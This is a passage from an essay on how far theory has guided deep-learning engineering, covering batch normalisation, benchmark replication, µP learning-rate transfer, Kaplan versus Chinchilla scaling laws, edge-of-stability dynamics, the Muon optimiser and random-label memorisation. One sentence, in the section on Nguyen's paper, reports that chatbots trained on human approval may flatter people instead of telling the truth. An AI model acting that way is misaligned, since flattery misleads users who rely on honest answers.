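The new explanation soon had problems of its own. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) examines the sharpness of the loss, meaning its curvature in the most curved direction. For a simple valley with loss ½λx², where λ is the sharpness, each step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by

1 − ηλ.

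If the sharpness λ is greater than 2/η, where η is the learning rate, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and training should fail. In experiments on many networks, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the loss kept falling unevenly. The same happened with batch normalisation, which did not make the loss effectively smoother along the training path, because the learning rate largely determined how sharp it became.

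When the researchers simulated training one of the networks with batch normalisation in extremely small steps, the sharpness of the loss rose from about 6 to about 2,228. A learning rate low enough to keep the sharpness below the limit throughout would have needed at least 16,622 steps, while training with a much higher rate took 329.

These experiments used the whole training set at every step, and the rule does not hold exactly when networks train on small batches, as they normally do. Batch normalisation may still help by letting a network tolerate a higher learning rate. So the smoothness explanation may be partly right, but it is weaker than it seemed in 2018.

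A smaller part of Santurkar and colleagues' explanation was a lemma stating that batch normalisation gives training a better starting point, closer to a good solution. Dannemann and Junike (2025) disproved it with a counterexample in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*. Researchers are still proposing new explanations. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that normalisation works by limiting a network's capacity, roughly the range of functions it can represent.

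Engineers have found that some networks work without normalisation. Transformers usually have layer normalisation, which takes the mean and variance over the neurons for one example instead of over a batch. In *Transformers without Normalization*, Zhu, Chen, LeCun and colleagues (2025) noticed that plotting these layers' outputs against their inputs often gives an S-shaped curve. They replaced each layer with tanh(αx), which has a similar shape and a learned parameter α, and the new networks did as well as the old ones or better. Later that year, *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025) reported a large-scale search for a better function. The best function it found, based on another S-shaped curve, outperformed both tanh(αx) and the usual normalisation layers on images, speech and DNA sequences.

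Any explanation of normalisation that depends on Transformers needing the means and variances themselves must therefore be wrong. Researchers reached this result partly by observing what a layer did and partly by searching through alternatives, without first knowing why normalisation works.

Ideas did play a part in the invention of batch normalisation. Ioffe and Szegedy designed the method to reduce internal covariate shift, and they knew from earlier work that networks train faster when their inputs have a mean of zero and a variance of one. The explanation based on internal covariate shift was mistaken, but it helped them find a useful method whose success didn't depend on it being true. Carnot similarly found the right limit on the efficiency of engines while mistakenly believing that heat is a fluid.

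### Did the benchmarks measure real progress?

If the field advances by selecting the methods that score best, the scores have to measure real improvement. Benjamin Recht, who had helped write Rahimi's speech, later tested whether a decade of competition had merely fitted models to the same test images. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), he and his colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them.

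When Recht and colleagues tested existing models on newly collected images, accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. But the models that did better on the old test sets nearly always did better on the new ones, and each point gained on an old set corresponded to a gain of more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mainly been exploiting quirks of the old test sets, the later models would have lost more of their advantage. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to the new photographs being slightly harder. A follow-up, *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), traced most of the ImageNet drop to errors in how the new photographs had been selected, leaving about 3.6 points unexplained.

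Researchers made much less progress in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar images close together. Their papers often claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of methods from a decade earlier. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) found that many of these papers had compared a new method on a strong network with an old method on a weaker one. Many had also used the test set to decide when to stop training. When Musgrave, Belongie and Lim gave every method the same network and the same automatic search for good hyperparameters, and kept the test set out of the tuning, the newer methods were only marginally better than the old ones, if at all.

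*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, by Narang and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about language models. They implemented many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and compared them on the same tasks. Most made no meaningful difference. The gated layer was one exception, but many of the other successful changes were also small, or their inventors had developed them in the same codebase. Narang and colleagues kept the hyperparameters fixed because they thought a useful change should work without retuning. This may have been unfair to some methods, but it was a reasonable test of whether an engineer could simply adopt them.

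These results are compatible because a benchmark can reliably show that one complete system is better than another while revealing little about which part is responsible. Image classifiers did become more accurate. In metric learning, much of the apparent improvement came from stronger networks developed for other purposes, but the papers credited it to their own methods. Hooker had warned about this kind of mistake in 1995.

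### Which inventions made training more efficient?

A 2024 study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of about 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

In one study, researchers removed modern components from a small Transformer, one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. The researchers also compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, the leading design for language models before the Transformer. At this small size, all the changes together reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so combining the results of individual ablations this way exaggerates the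 components' combined effect.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computation to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the computing budgets of 2023 gives a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers. Developers gained another factor of 3.7 by changing how they divided computation between larger models and more data. Everything else in the estimate contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. Because the factors multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compared them by their logarithms. By that measure, the switch to Transformers accounts for 72% of the gain, or 88% when combined with the change in how computation was divided.

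The total for 2023 is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had only 29 million parameters. Researchers have also spent much less effort learning to scale LSTMs, so better hyperparameters might narrow the gap. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two trends by 25% either way, the same two changes still accounted for most of the gain. Their total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate, and better training data may partly explain this.

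Neither of the two large gains required knowing why networks generalise. The Transformer's designers had practical reasons for their choices, such as processing all the words of a text at once, which suits modern chips. Researchers found the better balance between model size and data by measuring scaling laws more accurately.

The results fit Sutton's argument better than Donoho's. The largest gain came from a design that makes better use of more computation, while the many small improvements added fairly little. Sharing code surely helped the Transformer to spread, though. Gundlach and colleagues also note that some normalisation layers make training much more stable, even though they save little computation.

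How fast algorithms seem to improve also depends on what people compare them with. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers that use a mixture of experts, meaning that only some parts of the network process each word. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary Transformers, since the mixture of experts makes them about twice as efficient at every size.

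Testing designs and keeping the best ones is harder when their gains grow with scale. A design that looks mediocre in a small network could be the best one for a large network, and researchers who can afford only small experiments may discard it. Running larger experiments is one remedy, but an explanation that predicted which designs would benefit most from scale would be much cheaper.

### Why performance came to outrank understanding

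*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, by Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, tries to explain why the field developed in this way. Aeronautical engineers can rely on well-understood theory to keep a system within safe limits. Nguyen argues that careful testing has taken the place of such a theory in AI.

Deep learning has advanced without explanations partly because researchers can train networks directly on a measure of success. A computer can adjust a network again and again to raise its score, whereas doctors cannot run millions of quick trials on patients to improve a treatment. Scaling has also reduced the need for explanations. Developers can often improve neural networks by using more data and computation, while improving a program once took the expertise to design a better algorithm. Networks also change faster than the atoms and planets that physicists study, so engineers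 may have replaced a network by the time anyone has explained how it works.

Nguyen doesn't conclude that scores are enough. Test questions can end up in the training data, so a model gets credit for remembering the answers. A network can also learn a shortcut, as when image classifiers recognised cows much more readily on grass than on a beach. Chatbots trained on people's approval may flatter them instead of telling the truth. Even a fair ranking can change when the organisers choose slightly different tasks.

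Nguyen considers understanding more important than performance for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. A good score shows what a system did in tests, but designers also need to know what a powerful system would do in untested situations, including those where a mistake could be catastrophic.

Nguyen thinks performance need not come first in every kind of AI. Early researchers wrote programs that manipulated symbols by explicit rules. People could follow each step, but the programs failed outside narrow settings. Later statistical methods were simple enough for theorists to analyse, and making the models larger did not reliably improve them, so theory had more influence on their design. Nguyen expects AI agents, which plan and act over long periods, to make researchers favour performance even more unless theorists make a major breakthrough.

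## When has explanation improved engineering practice?

Trying many designs and keeping the best works well when each trial is cheap. But a very large model can cost so much to train that its developers can afford only one attempt, so they choose its hyperparameters from what they know about smaller models. Explanation should be most useful in such cases. Simon and colleagues cite hyperparameter transfer, scaling laws and some newer optimisers as signs that theory already helps engineers. How strongly these examples show that explanation helps depends on what researchers had explained when engineers adopted each result, how much it improved practice, and whether trial and error would have produced the same result.

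### Tuning a small model in place of a large one

Training wastes computation if the learning rate is too low and fails if it is too high. The best rate changes with the size of the network. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened the layers of a small image classifier from 256 units to 8,192 and found that the best rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very poor results in the widest one.

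The reason lies in how a neuron adds up its inputs. A neuron with n inputs computes

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where the inputs x are typically about 1 in size. Before training, the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel. Training changes this. The optimiser Adam divides each gradient by its own recent size, so at each step every weight moves by about the learning rate η, however large or small its gradient is. The direction in which a weight moves depends on its input, so the n changes tend to push h the same way instead of cancelling. One step therefore shifts h by about

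Δh ≈ nη.

With η = 0.01 and a width of 256, the shift is about 2.56. At a width of 4,096 it would be about 41, which is enough to wreck what the next layer has learned. To keep the shift the same at every width n, η has to be proportional to 1/n. The larger network is 16 times as wide, so its rate should be 0.01/16 = 0.000625.

This rule applies to hidden layers, but not to the embedding layer, which turns each word into a list of numbers. The embedding layer looks up one row of a table and doesn't sum over n inputs, so its learning rate should stay the same at every width. Yang and colleagues also gave the output layer smaller starting weights and changed a scaling factor in the attention layers. They call the full set of rules the maximal update parametrisation, or µP. Under µP, the best learning rate hardly changes as a network gets wider, so an engineer can tune a small network, called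 a proxy, and copy its settings to a large one.

Microsoft's blog post *µTransfer* presents the method as a result of fundamental research. Yang had developed the mathematics in earlier papers on how infinitely wide networks could learn features at all.

### What engineers gained from it

The best-known test used a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters and a width of 4,096. Yang and colleagues tuned a proxy 168 times smaller, with about 40 million parameters and a width of 256. The search used 7% as much computation as training the large model once. The resulting large model did better than the published GPT-3 of the same size and about as well as one twice as large.

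Some of the improvement in loss, from 2.03 to 1.98, may have come from other differences between the two training runs. Yang and colleagues retrained the original model to rule out differences in the code, but later discovered that they had given it an older form of attention than the new model had. They had also trained the new model with more precise arithmetic, because training kept failing at the usual precision.

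A smaller experiment on translating German into English gives better evidence because both methods used the same amount of computation. That allowed 5 random trials when tuning the full model directly, or 64 when tuning a proxy a quarter as wide and transferring the settings. Yang and colleagues repeated each search 25 times. The median translation score was 35.00 for direct tuning and 35.33 for transfer. The methods differed more in reliability. A quarter of the direct searches ended at 33.62 or below, while the corresponding figure for transfer was 35.27. Copying settings from the small model without µP made training fail altogether.

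The method also helps find faults. When a network of width 8,192 broke down partway through training, Yang and colleagues converted its settings to a width of 256 and reproduced the failure. They could then examine the small network with little compute, and they found that the scores in its attention layers were growing out of control. The large network had the same problem.

Many developers have since adopted µP or something like it. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025) reports that many language models with published training recipes use a variant of µP. It also reports that Meta used an internal technique called MetaP for Llama 4, and that xAI appears to have used µP for Grok-2, judging by configuration files.

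### The gap between the theory and its success

The theory describes what happens as width goes to infinity, and real networks are far from that limit. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, list the assumptions that fail. The theory assumes few training steps compared with the width, but real runs have far more steps than units in a layer. It assumes the dataset stays the same size as the network grows, but developers usually enlarge both together. It also assumes that each update lines up fully with the inputs, which is why the n changes in the derivation add up instead of cancelling.

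Even if all the assumptions held, the theory would imply only that the best learning rate converges as the model gets wider. A small proxy model is useful only if this happens at a modest width. The proxy must be wide enough that its best learning rate is close to the large model's, but it must still perform much worse, since otherwise nobody would need the large model. Yang and colleagues called this early convergence a theoretical puzzle and left it open.

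Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, worked out how early is early enough. Suppose that the loss of a network of width n is above its limiting value by about n^(−α), and that its best hyperparameters differ from their limiting values by about n^(−β). Near the best setting, the loss curve is shaped like the bottom of a bowl, so a small error in the setting costs about the square of that error, or n^(−2β). Transfer beats tuning the large model directly when this cost shrinks faster than the loss gap does, which means when

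β > α/2.

The best learning rate for a narrow network is not guaranteed to be the best for a wider one. Ghosh and colleagues built an artificial task in which the best rate stayed the same up to a width of 8,192 and then jumped, so a rate tuned on a narrower network would have been a poor choice for networks wider than that.

They suggest that real language models avoid this because a few directions of change in each layer account for most of the fall in loss. Progress in those directions is almost the same at every width, and it largely determines the best learning rate. Extra width lowers the loss further through many weaker directions that hardly affect the best rate. Their measurements on Transformers of different widths fit this account, but it remains a conjecture. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under µP* (2025) proves that the best rate converges as width grows, but only for networks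 without activation functions. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that convergence alone doesn't make transfer worthwhile.

### Which part of the theory does the work?

Two groups analyzed the method and found that it doesn't work quite as its inventors thought. Kosson and colleagues studied its interaction with weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each step. The updates make the weights larger and the decay makes them smaller, until the two effects balance. From then on, the size of each update relative to the weights is proportional to √(ηλ).

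µP prescribes lowering the learning rate η for a wider network and leaving the weight decay λ alone. Cutting η by a factor of 16 in this way makes relative updates four times smaller. But when Kosson and colleagues trained language models, the learning rate transferred well only if they also raised λ by a factor of 16, which cancels the reduction and makes relative updates equal at every width. The theory assumes that updates line up with the inputs, but they did so only briefly, at the start of training. After that, weight decay kept learning consistent across widths by overriding µP. Kosson and colleagues concluded that the lower learning rate acts mainly as a warm-up, an initial period of smaller steps, and they could largely replace it with a stronger warm-up schedule.

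Kalra and Barkeshli asked which of µP's changes matter if the learning rate already falls as 1/n in every layer. Four differences then remain: the learning rates for the embedding layer and the normalisation layers, the starting weights of the output layer, and the attention factor. They trained models with all 16 combinations of these settings. Raising only the embedding layer's learning rate was enough to match µP almost exactly, and lowering that rate in µP brought the instability back. Changing this rate therefore changed the result in both directions, as Woodward's account of explanation requires.

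This result corrects the theory's emphasis but doesn't refute it. Yang and colleagues had warned in 2022 that lowering the learning rate everywhere would leave wide models with word embeddings that barely learn. The two later findings are compatible, because Kalra and Barkeshli kept ηλ constant in all their comparisons and so already included the kind of weight decay that Kosson and colleagues found necessary.

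Engineers still need other rules for cases the theory doesn't cover. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), µP transferred well to wider image models but not to a much deeper one. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) reports that longer training runs need lower learning rates even under µP, and adds a separate rule for run length. For weight decay, *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) lists three published recommendations. One makes it inversely proportional to the amount of text, another to the width, and the third to the square root of the amount of text times the model size. These recommendations contradict one another and conflict with observations that larger models benefit from more weight decay.

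### Would trial and error have found the rule?

Engineers could have found part of it. Anyone who trains networks of several widths and plots the best learning rate for each will see it fall, and can extend the line. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, did this for models with between 550 million and 3 billion parameters. They fitted a formula in which the best rate is proportional to

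N^(−0.22) × D^(−0.35),

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. Doubling the model lowers the best rate by about 14%, and doubling the text lowers it by about 22%. They then trained models with 4 billion and 12 billion parameters, using either this formula or an extended version of µP. The formula won at both sizes. After a final phase of training, the smaller model answered 43.5% of the questions in a broad English test correctly, compared with 42.2% for the model tuned by transfer. On a similar Chinese test the scores were 42.8% and 40.6%.

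Zhou and colleagues also found why µP helped so little. Their models included a newer component that normalises the numbers going into the attention scores. When they left its effect out of the calculation, the scores grew with width, as Yang and colleagues had described. When they included it, the scores stayed under control. Engineers had already dealt with one of the problems µP was meant to solve when they added this component to the network.

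So a fitted formula can now tune this kind of model at least as well. But fitting it required experiments on models with up to 3 billion parameters, while Yang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 using a proxy model with 40 million. Zhou and colleagues extended their formula only to models four times as large as the biggest they had used to fit it, and they don't know how much further it would hold.

Engineers would have had more difficulty finding the change to the embedding layer by trial and error. A search over one learning rate for the whole network cannot reveal that one layer needs a different rule, and a large Transformer has many parts that an engineer could treat separately. Kalra and Barkeshli needed to test only 16 combinations because the theory had narrowed the possibilities to four changes. The theory was wrong about how much most of them mattered, but the important change was among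 the four.

### Dividing computing power between size and data

Scaling laws have affected even larger decisions. A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a big model on a little text or a smaller model on more. For a language model with N parameters trained on D tokens (words or pieces of words), the number of arithmetic operations is roughly

C ≈ 6ND,

so doubling the model means halving the text. The question is which combination gives the lowest loss.

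In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many small models and fitted a power law to estimate the best model size for a given amount of compute, C. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the exercise and got a different answer. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that it grows as C^0.50 (Pearce and Song, 2024, *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*).

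The difference grows with the amount of computation. With 100 times as much computation, the best model under the first law is 100^0.73, or about 29, times larger and is trained on only 3.5 times as much text. Under the second law, model size and the amount of text both increase 10 times. Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so for about two years developers built models that were too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

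Hoffmann and colleagues tested their law by training Chinchilla, a model with about 67 billion parameters, on roughly 1.5 trillion tokens of text. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was about four times as large and used a similar amount of computation, so it was trained on only about a quarter as much text. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher. A smaller model is also cheaper to use because it needs fewer operations to produce each word, so developers saved money long after training had ended.

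### Where the first law went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the earlier law's error to the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and Kaplan and colleagues had not matched this schedule to the length of each run. The explanation was plausible, and nobody published another for two years.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested it with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first copied the main choices of Kaplan and colleagues and got a similar law. (Kaplan's direct fit had given an exponent of 0.88, which a later adjustment reduced to 0.73.) Then they corrected the choices one after another. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web pages:

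| Set-up | Exponent | Growth of the best model with 100 times the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's choices | 0.835 | 47 times |
| Counting the computation in the last layer | 0.706 | 26 times |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 16 times |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run | 0.571 | 14 times |
| Constant learning rate after warm-up, with the optimiser tuned for each model size | 0.497 | 10 times |

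Kaplan and colleagues left out the last layer when they counted operations. That layer makes up a larger share of a smaller model, so in Porian's models, omitting it understated the computation by about 90% for the smallest and about 10% for the largest.

The warm-up caused a similar distortion. Kaplan and colleagues gave every model the same warm-up of about 1.6 billion tokens. At the smallest budgets, this was longer than the best amount of training. Those models had to train on more text than was optimal to finish the warm-up, which left less of the budget for size. The best model therefore looked too small at low budgets, and the line plotting best model size against budget came out too steep.

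The remaining error came from using the same batch size for all models, which was so large that small models trained for only a few hundred steps. When Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one of Adam's settings separately for each model size, the exponent fell to almost exactly the value that Hoffmann and colleagues had found. They got this result without lowering the learning rate during training, which refutes Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 explanation of why the old law failed, although their new law was right.

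Pearce and Song partly disagreed. They attributed most of the gap to counting only some of the parameters and to the experiments' small scale, and showed that repeating Hoffmann's analysis under those conditions gives exponents close to Kaplan's. Both groups agree that the distortion came from the smallest models. Porian and colleagues, who trained new models instead of simulating them, have the stronger evidence that warm-up and tuning also mattered.

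### Does a law that nobody can derive count as understanding?

A power law fitted the data extremely well at every stage of Porian's experiment. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, Kaplan's choices scored 0.999 and the final set-up scored 0.997, so people could not tell from the fit that the exponent was wrong. A derivation might have revealed the error, but theorists don't yet have one. Simon and colleagues list candidate explanations based on the number of dimensions along which the data vary, the way networks pack many features into few neurons, or power laws in the tasks themselves.

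By Woodward's standard, a scaling law still provides some understanding, because a developer can use it to predict how the best model size would change with the budget. But the relationship has to remain stable when other things change. Kaplan's exponent changed when Porian and colleagues altered the warm-up, so it described one way of training small models, not language models in general. Hoffmann's exponent has been more stable, but it may also fail under some conditions. For example, Porian and colleagues trained on text with almost no repetition, and their law doesn't cover the case where a developer has run out of new text.

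Chinchilla's gain in compute efficiency came from better measurement. Hoffmann and colleagues didn't need to know why loss follows a power law, or even why the earlier study had gone wrong. Two years later, Porian and colleagues explained the earlier study's error. Their explanation is about the experiments rather than about learning, but it is useful to anyone who plans to extrapolate from small models. It shows that those models need to be tuned properly first, because poor tuning that does little harm at large sizes can hurt small models enough to change the slope of the fitted line.

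### Why training survives at the edge of stability

Theorists have more mathematics to draw on for optimisers than for any other part of deep learning, but this is also where practical results have surprised them most. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues described one such surprise, the edge of stability, in which networks keep improving even when the sharpness of the loss has reached 2/η, where η is the learning rate. Training should fail beyond this limit.

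Later work explains why the networks don't fail. A loss with two parameters, x and s, shows the idea:

L = ½sx² − cs,

where c is a small positive number. Near x = 0, s is roughly the sharpness. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − ηs and changes s by η(c − ½x²). While s is below 2/η, x shrinks towards zero and s rises slowly, because of c. Once s passes 2/η, x begins to swing from side to side in growing jumps. But when x² exceeds 2c, the change in s becomes negative, so the sharpness falls back below the limit and the swings die down. Then the cycle starts again.

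Simon and colleagues describe a general version of this argument, which Alex Damian and colleagues published in 2022. In a real network, too, the swings push the parameters towards places where the loss is less curved. In 2025 Cohen and colleagues showed that, averaged over the swings, training follows a smooth path, as if the loss included a penalty for curvature. The learning rate sets the strength of the penalty. This description closely matches how realistic networks train with several optimisers, provided every step uses the whole training set. Researchers have yet to extend it fully to the small batches that engineers normally use, and they don't know why sharpness rises or how it affects generalisation.

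So far this work mostly explains what engineers were already doing. They had found by trial that high learning rates work and that a warm-up helps, much as Cornish engineers had found that high-pressure steam saves coal before Carnot explained it. But the work has made some results easier to interpret. Kalra and Barkeshli use it to explain why one of µP's four changes, to the starting weights of the output layer, made so little difference. The standard weights make the loss sharper at first, but the warm-up brings the sharpness down to a level that depends on the learning rate, so the initial difference disappears.

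### Muon, a product of theory and competition

Theory contributed more directly to the design of Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024. Muon treats the weights of a layer as a matrix, rather than as separate numbers as Adam does, and its update rule is based on how much an update to the whole matrix can change the layer's output.

For an input of a given length, the largest possible change is proportional to the update's largest singular value, which measures how much the matrix stretches inputs in the direction where it stretches them most. Suppose that this value must not exceed η. If the gradient is G = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the directions, then the permitted update that lowers the loss fastest is

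ΔW = −ηUVᵀ.

Muon keeps the directions of the gradient but makes all its singular values equal. If the singular values are 10, 1 and 0.1, an ordinary gradient step moves a hundred times less in the weakest direction than in the strongest, while a Muon step moves equally far in all three. Rahimi's two-layer network had stalled because gradient descent made so little progress in its weak directions.

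This reasoning grew out of Shampoo, an optimiser from 2018 that also works with whole matrices. But Muon was developed in a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the shortest time, and its design reflects that. Calculating singular values exactly is slow, so Muon approximates the result with a few matrix multiplications. Jordan and colleagues adjusted the numbers in that approximation for speed and accepted singular values that are only roughly equal, because the models trained just as well. They also kept Adam for the embedding and output layers. In 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters.

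The derivation shows that Muon's step is the best under a particular limit on the size of the update. It doesn't show that this is the right limit for training a language model, or that the best single step leads to the best result after thousands of steps. Simon and colleagues still list why Adam and Muon beat simpler optimisers as an open problem in the field.

### How large are the gains from new optimisers?

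Inventors of new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the version of Adam that most developers use. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) checked such claims by tuning every optimiser carefully and comparing them at the end of training, across several model sizes and amounts of text.

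Most of the claimed advantage disappeared. Many earlier comparisons had tuned the new method more thoroughly than the old one, or had given both the same hyperparameters, which is unfair because settings that suit one optimiser may not suit another. Optimisers that work with whole matrices, such as Muon, did beat a well-tuned AdamW. They were 1.4 times as fast for models with 100 million parameters, saving about 29% of the computation, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion, saving about 9%.

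A 9% saving is still worthwhile when a training run costs millions of dollars. The trend is less encouraging, because the advantage shrinks with scale, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage over older designs grew. Wen's largest models were far smaller than those that companies train, so the experiments don't show whether the advantage levels off or vanishes at larger scales.

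Muon is therefore a modest success for theory. People might have found it by trial and error, but they would have had little reason to try making all the singular values equal, which takes extra computation at every step and discards information about which directions matter most. The contest then showed that the idea worked on a small model, which the derivation could not show.

To find out how much Muon helps a large model, researchers have to tune both Muon and Adam at that size or know how to transfer their settings from smaller models. Transferring settings takes much less compute, but it depends on an explanation that is still incomplete. Ghosh and colleagues found that the fall in loss was spread over many more directions with Muon than with Adam, so their account of why the best learning rate settles early may not apply to Muon.

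## Should explanation aim at single puzzles or at a general theory?

The explanations that have helped engineers so far are mostly about how to train a network. They don't explain why a trained network does well on examples it has never seen. Theorists have worked on that question for decades, but a simple experiment in 2016 showed that their standard answer fails for deep networks. Since then, some researchers have tried to explain surprising observations one at a time, while others hope for a general theory of how networks learn. An explanation of one odd effect may not apply to other networks, and a general theory may take decades or never be found.

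### Networks that memorise random labels

The standard answer came from statistical learning theory, which treats learning as choosing a function from a set of candidates. The capacity of the set is, roughly, how flexibly it can fit any data at all. If the capacity is low and the chosen function still fits many examples, the fit is unlikely to be luck, so the function should also do well on new examples. Theorems make this precise by putting an upper limit on the generalisation gap. This limit rises with capacity and falls with the number of examples. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) present these theorems as support for a version of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simplicity.

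Deep networks often have far more parameters than training examples, so the theorems gave only very weak guarantees about them. But networks might be simpler in practice if gradient descent or regularisation (techniques that discourage complicated solutions) confines them to a small part of what they can represent.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested these ideas on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They replaced every label with a random one, so a frog might count as a truck throughout training. The labels then had nothing to do with the pictures, and a network could fit them only by memorising. Zhang and colleagues left the hyperparameters as they were and compared the results with ordinary training. These are the accuracies without weight decay or altered copies of the images:

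| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test | Random labels: training / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Plain network with three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy. The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, and training time increased by only a small factor. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network memorised 95.2% of the random labels and scored 0.11% on the test images, where guessing gives 0.1%. Networks could also memorise labels for images of pure noise.

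Zhang and colleagues also randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels. The networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. A network can therefore learn a real pattern and memorise the exceptions at the same time.

### Why the standard account failed

Suppose a theorem guarantees that training accuracy exceeds test accuracy by at most B percentage points, where B depends on the network, the training method and the number of examples, but not on the labels. The guarantee must then also hold for random labels. With random labels, the small Inception network had a training accuracy of 100% and a test accuracy of 9.8%, so B must be at least about 90. With the true labels, the theorem therefore guarantees a test accuracy of only about 10%, which is no better than guessing, and cannot explain why the network reached 85.8%.

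One common measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, makes the connection especially direct. For a set of functions H and examples x₁ to xₙ, it is

R(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ],

where each σᵢ is +1 or −1 by the toss of a fair coin and h(xᵢ) is the function's answer, also +1 or −1. If H contains only one function, its answers agree with the coins about half the time and the average is 0. If H contains a function to match every sequence of tosses, the value is 1, the highest possible, and the resulting limit on the generalisation gap says nothing. Training on random labels comes close to measuring this quantity.

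The experiment also counts against the idea that gradient descent reaches only simple functions, because gradient descent found functions that fitted the random labels. Regularisation isn't the main reason for generalisation either. Turning off weight decay and random cropping lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 89.1% to 85.8%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell further, from 77.8% to 59.8%, but was still far above chance. Even with dropout and weight decay on, the ImageNet network memorised 91% of the random labels.

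Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) write in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?* that we could learn "nothing at all" about a network's performance on new data from its performance in training.

The theorems remain true. As Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, the theorems show that low capacity is necessary for a guarantee that holds for any data. A very flexible network can still do well on particular data without such a guarantee. The experiment also does not rule out explanations that take the labels into account, since these can treat the two cases differently.

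### Is the answer that training prefers simple functions?

Zhang and colleagues examined one such explanation in linear models. Suppose a model has two weights and a single training example, with inputs 1 and 2 and the correct output 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, including (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2). Gradient descent that starts from zero can only move along the direction of the input, so it ends at (1, 2). This solution has the smallest norm, or overall size, of all the solutions, even though nothing in the training objective favors small weights.

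This preference might explain why the solutions generalise, but the size of the weights predicted generalisation poorly. A linear method that fitted a set of handwritten digits exactly had a test error of 1.2% and a weight norm of about 220. When Zhang and colleagues first processed the images with wavelets, which pick out edges and textures, the error halved to 0.6% but the norm rose to about 390.

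Many later explanations make a similar claim, that training picks the simplest of the functions that fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that "simple" has changed its meaning, because the old theorems were about the capacity of a whole set of functions, while the new explanations are about single functions. The researchers know of no theorem that links the simplicity of a single function to generalisation. People also disagree about what makes a function simple. The curves sin(αx) have only one parameter, but choosing α well can match any labels on any number of suitably placed points.

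The claim may be right, but it needs a definition of simplicity and evidence that simplicity helps on real data. Simon and colleagues count among their field's open problems whether networks minimise some precise kind of complexity and, if so, which kind.

### Three popular puzzles

Without a general account of generalisation, researchers paid much attention to observations that seemed to contradict what they expected. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* examines three of these, which Jeffares and van der Schaar call edge cases because they challenge researchers' intuitions but rarely matter in practice.

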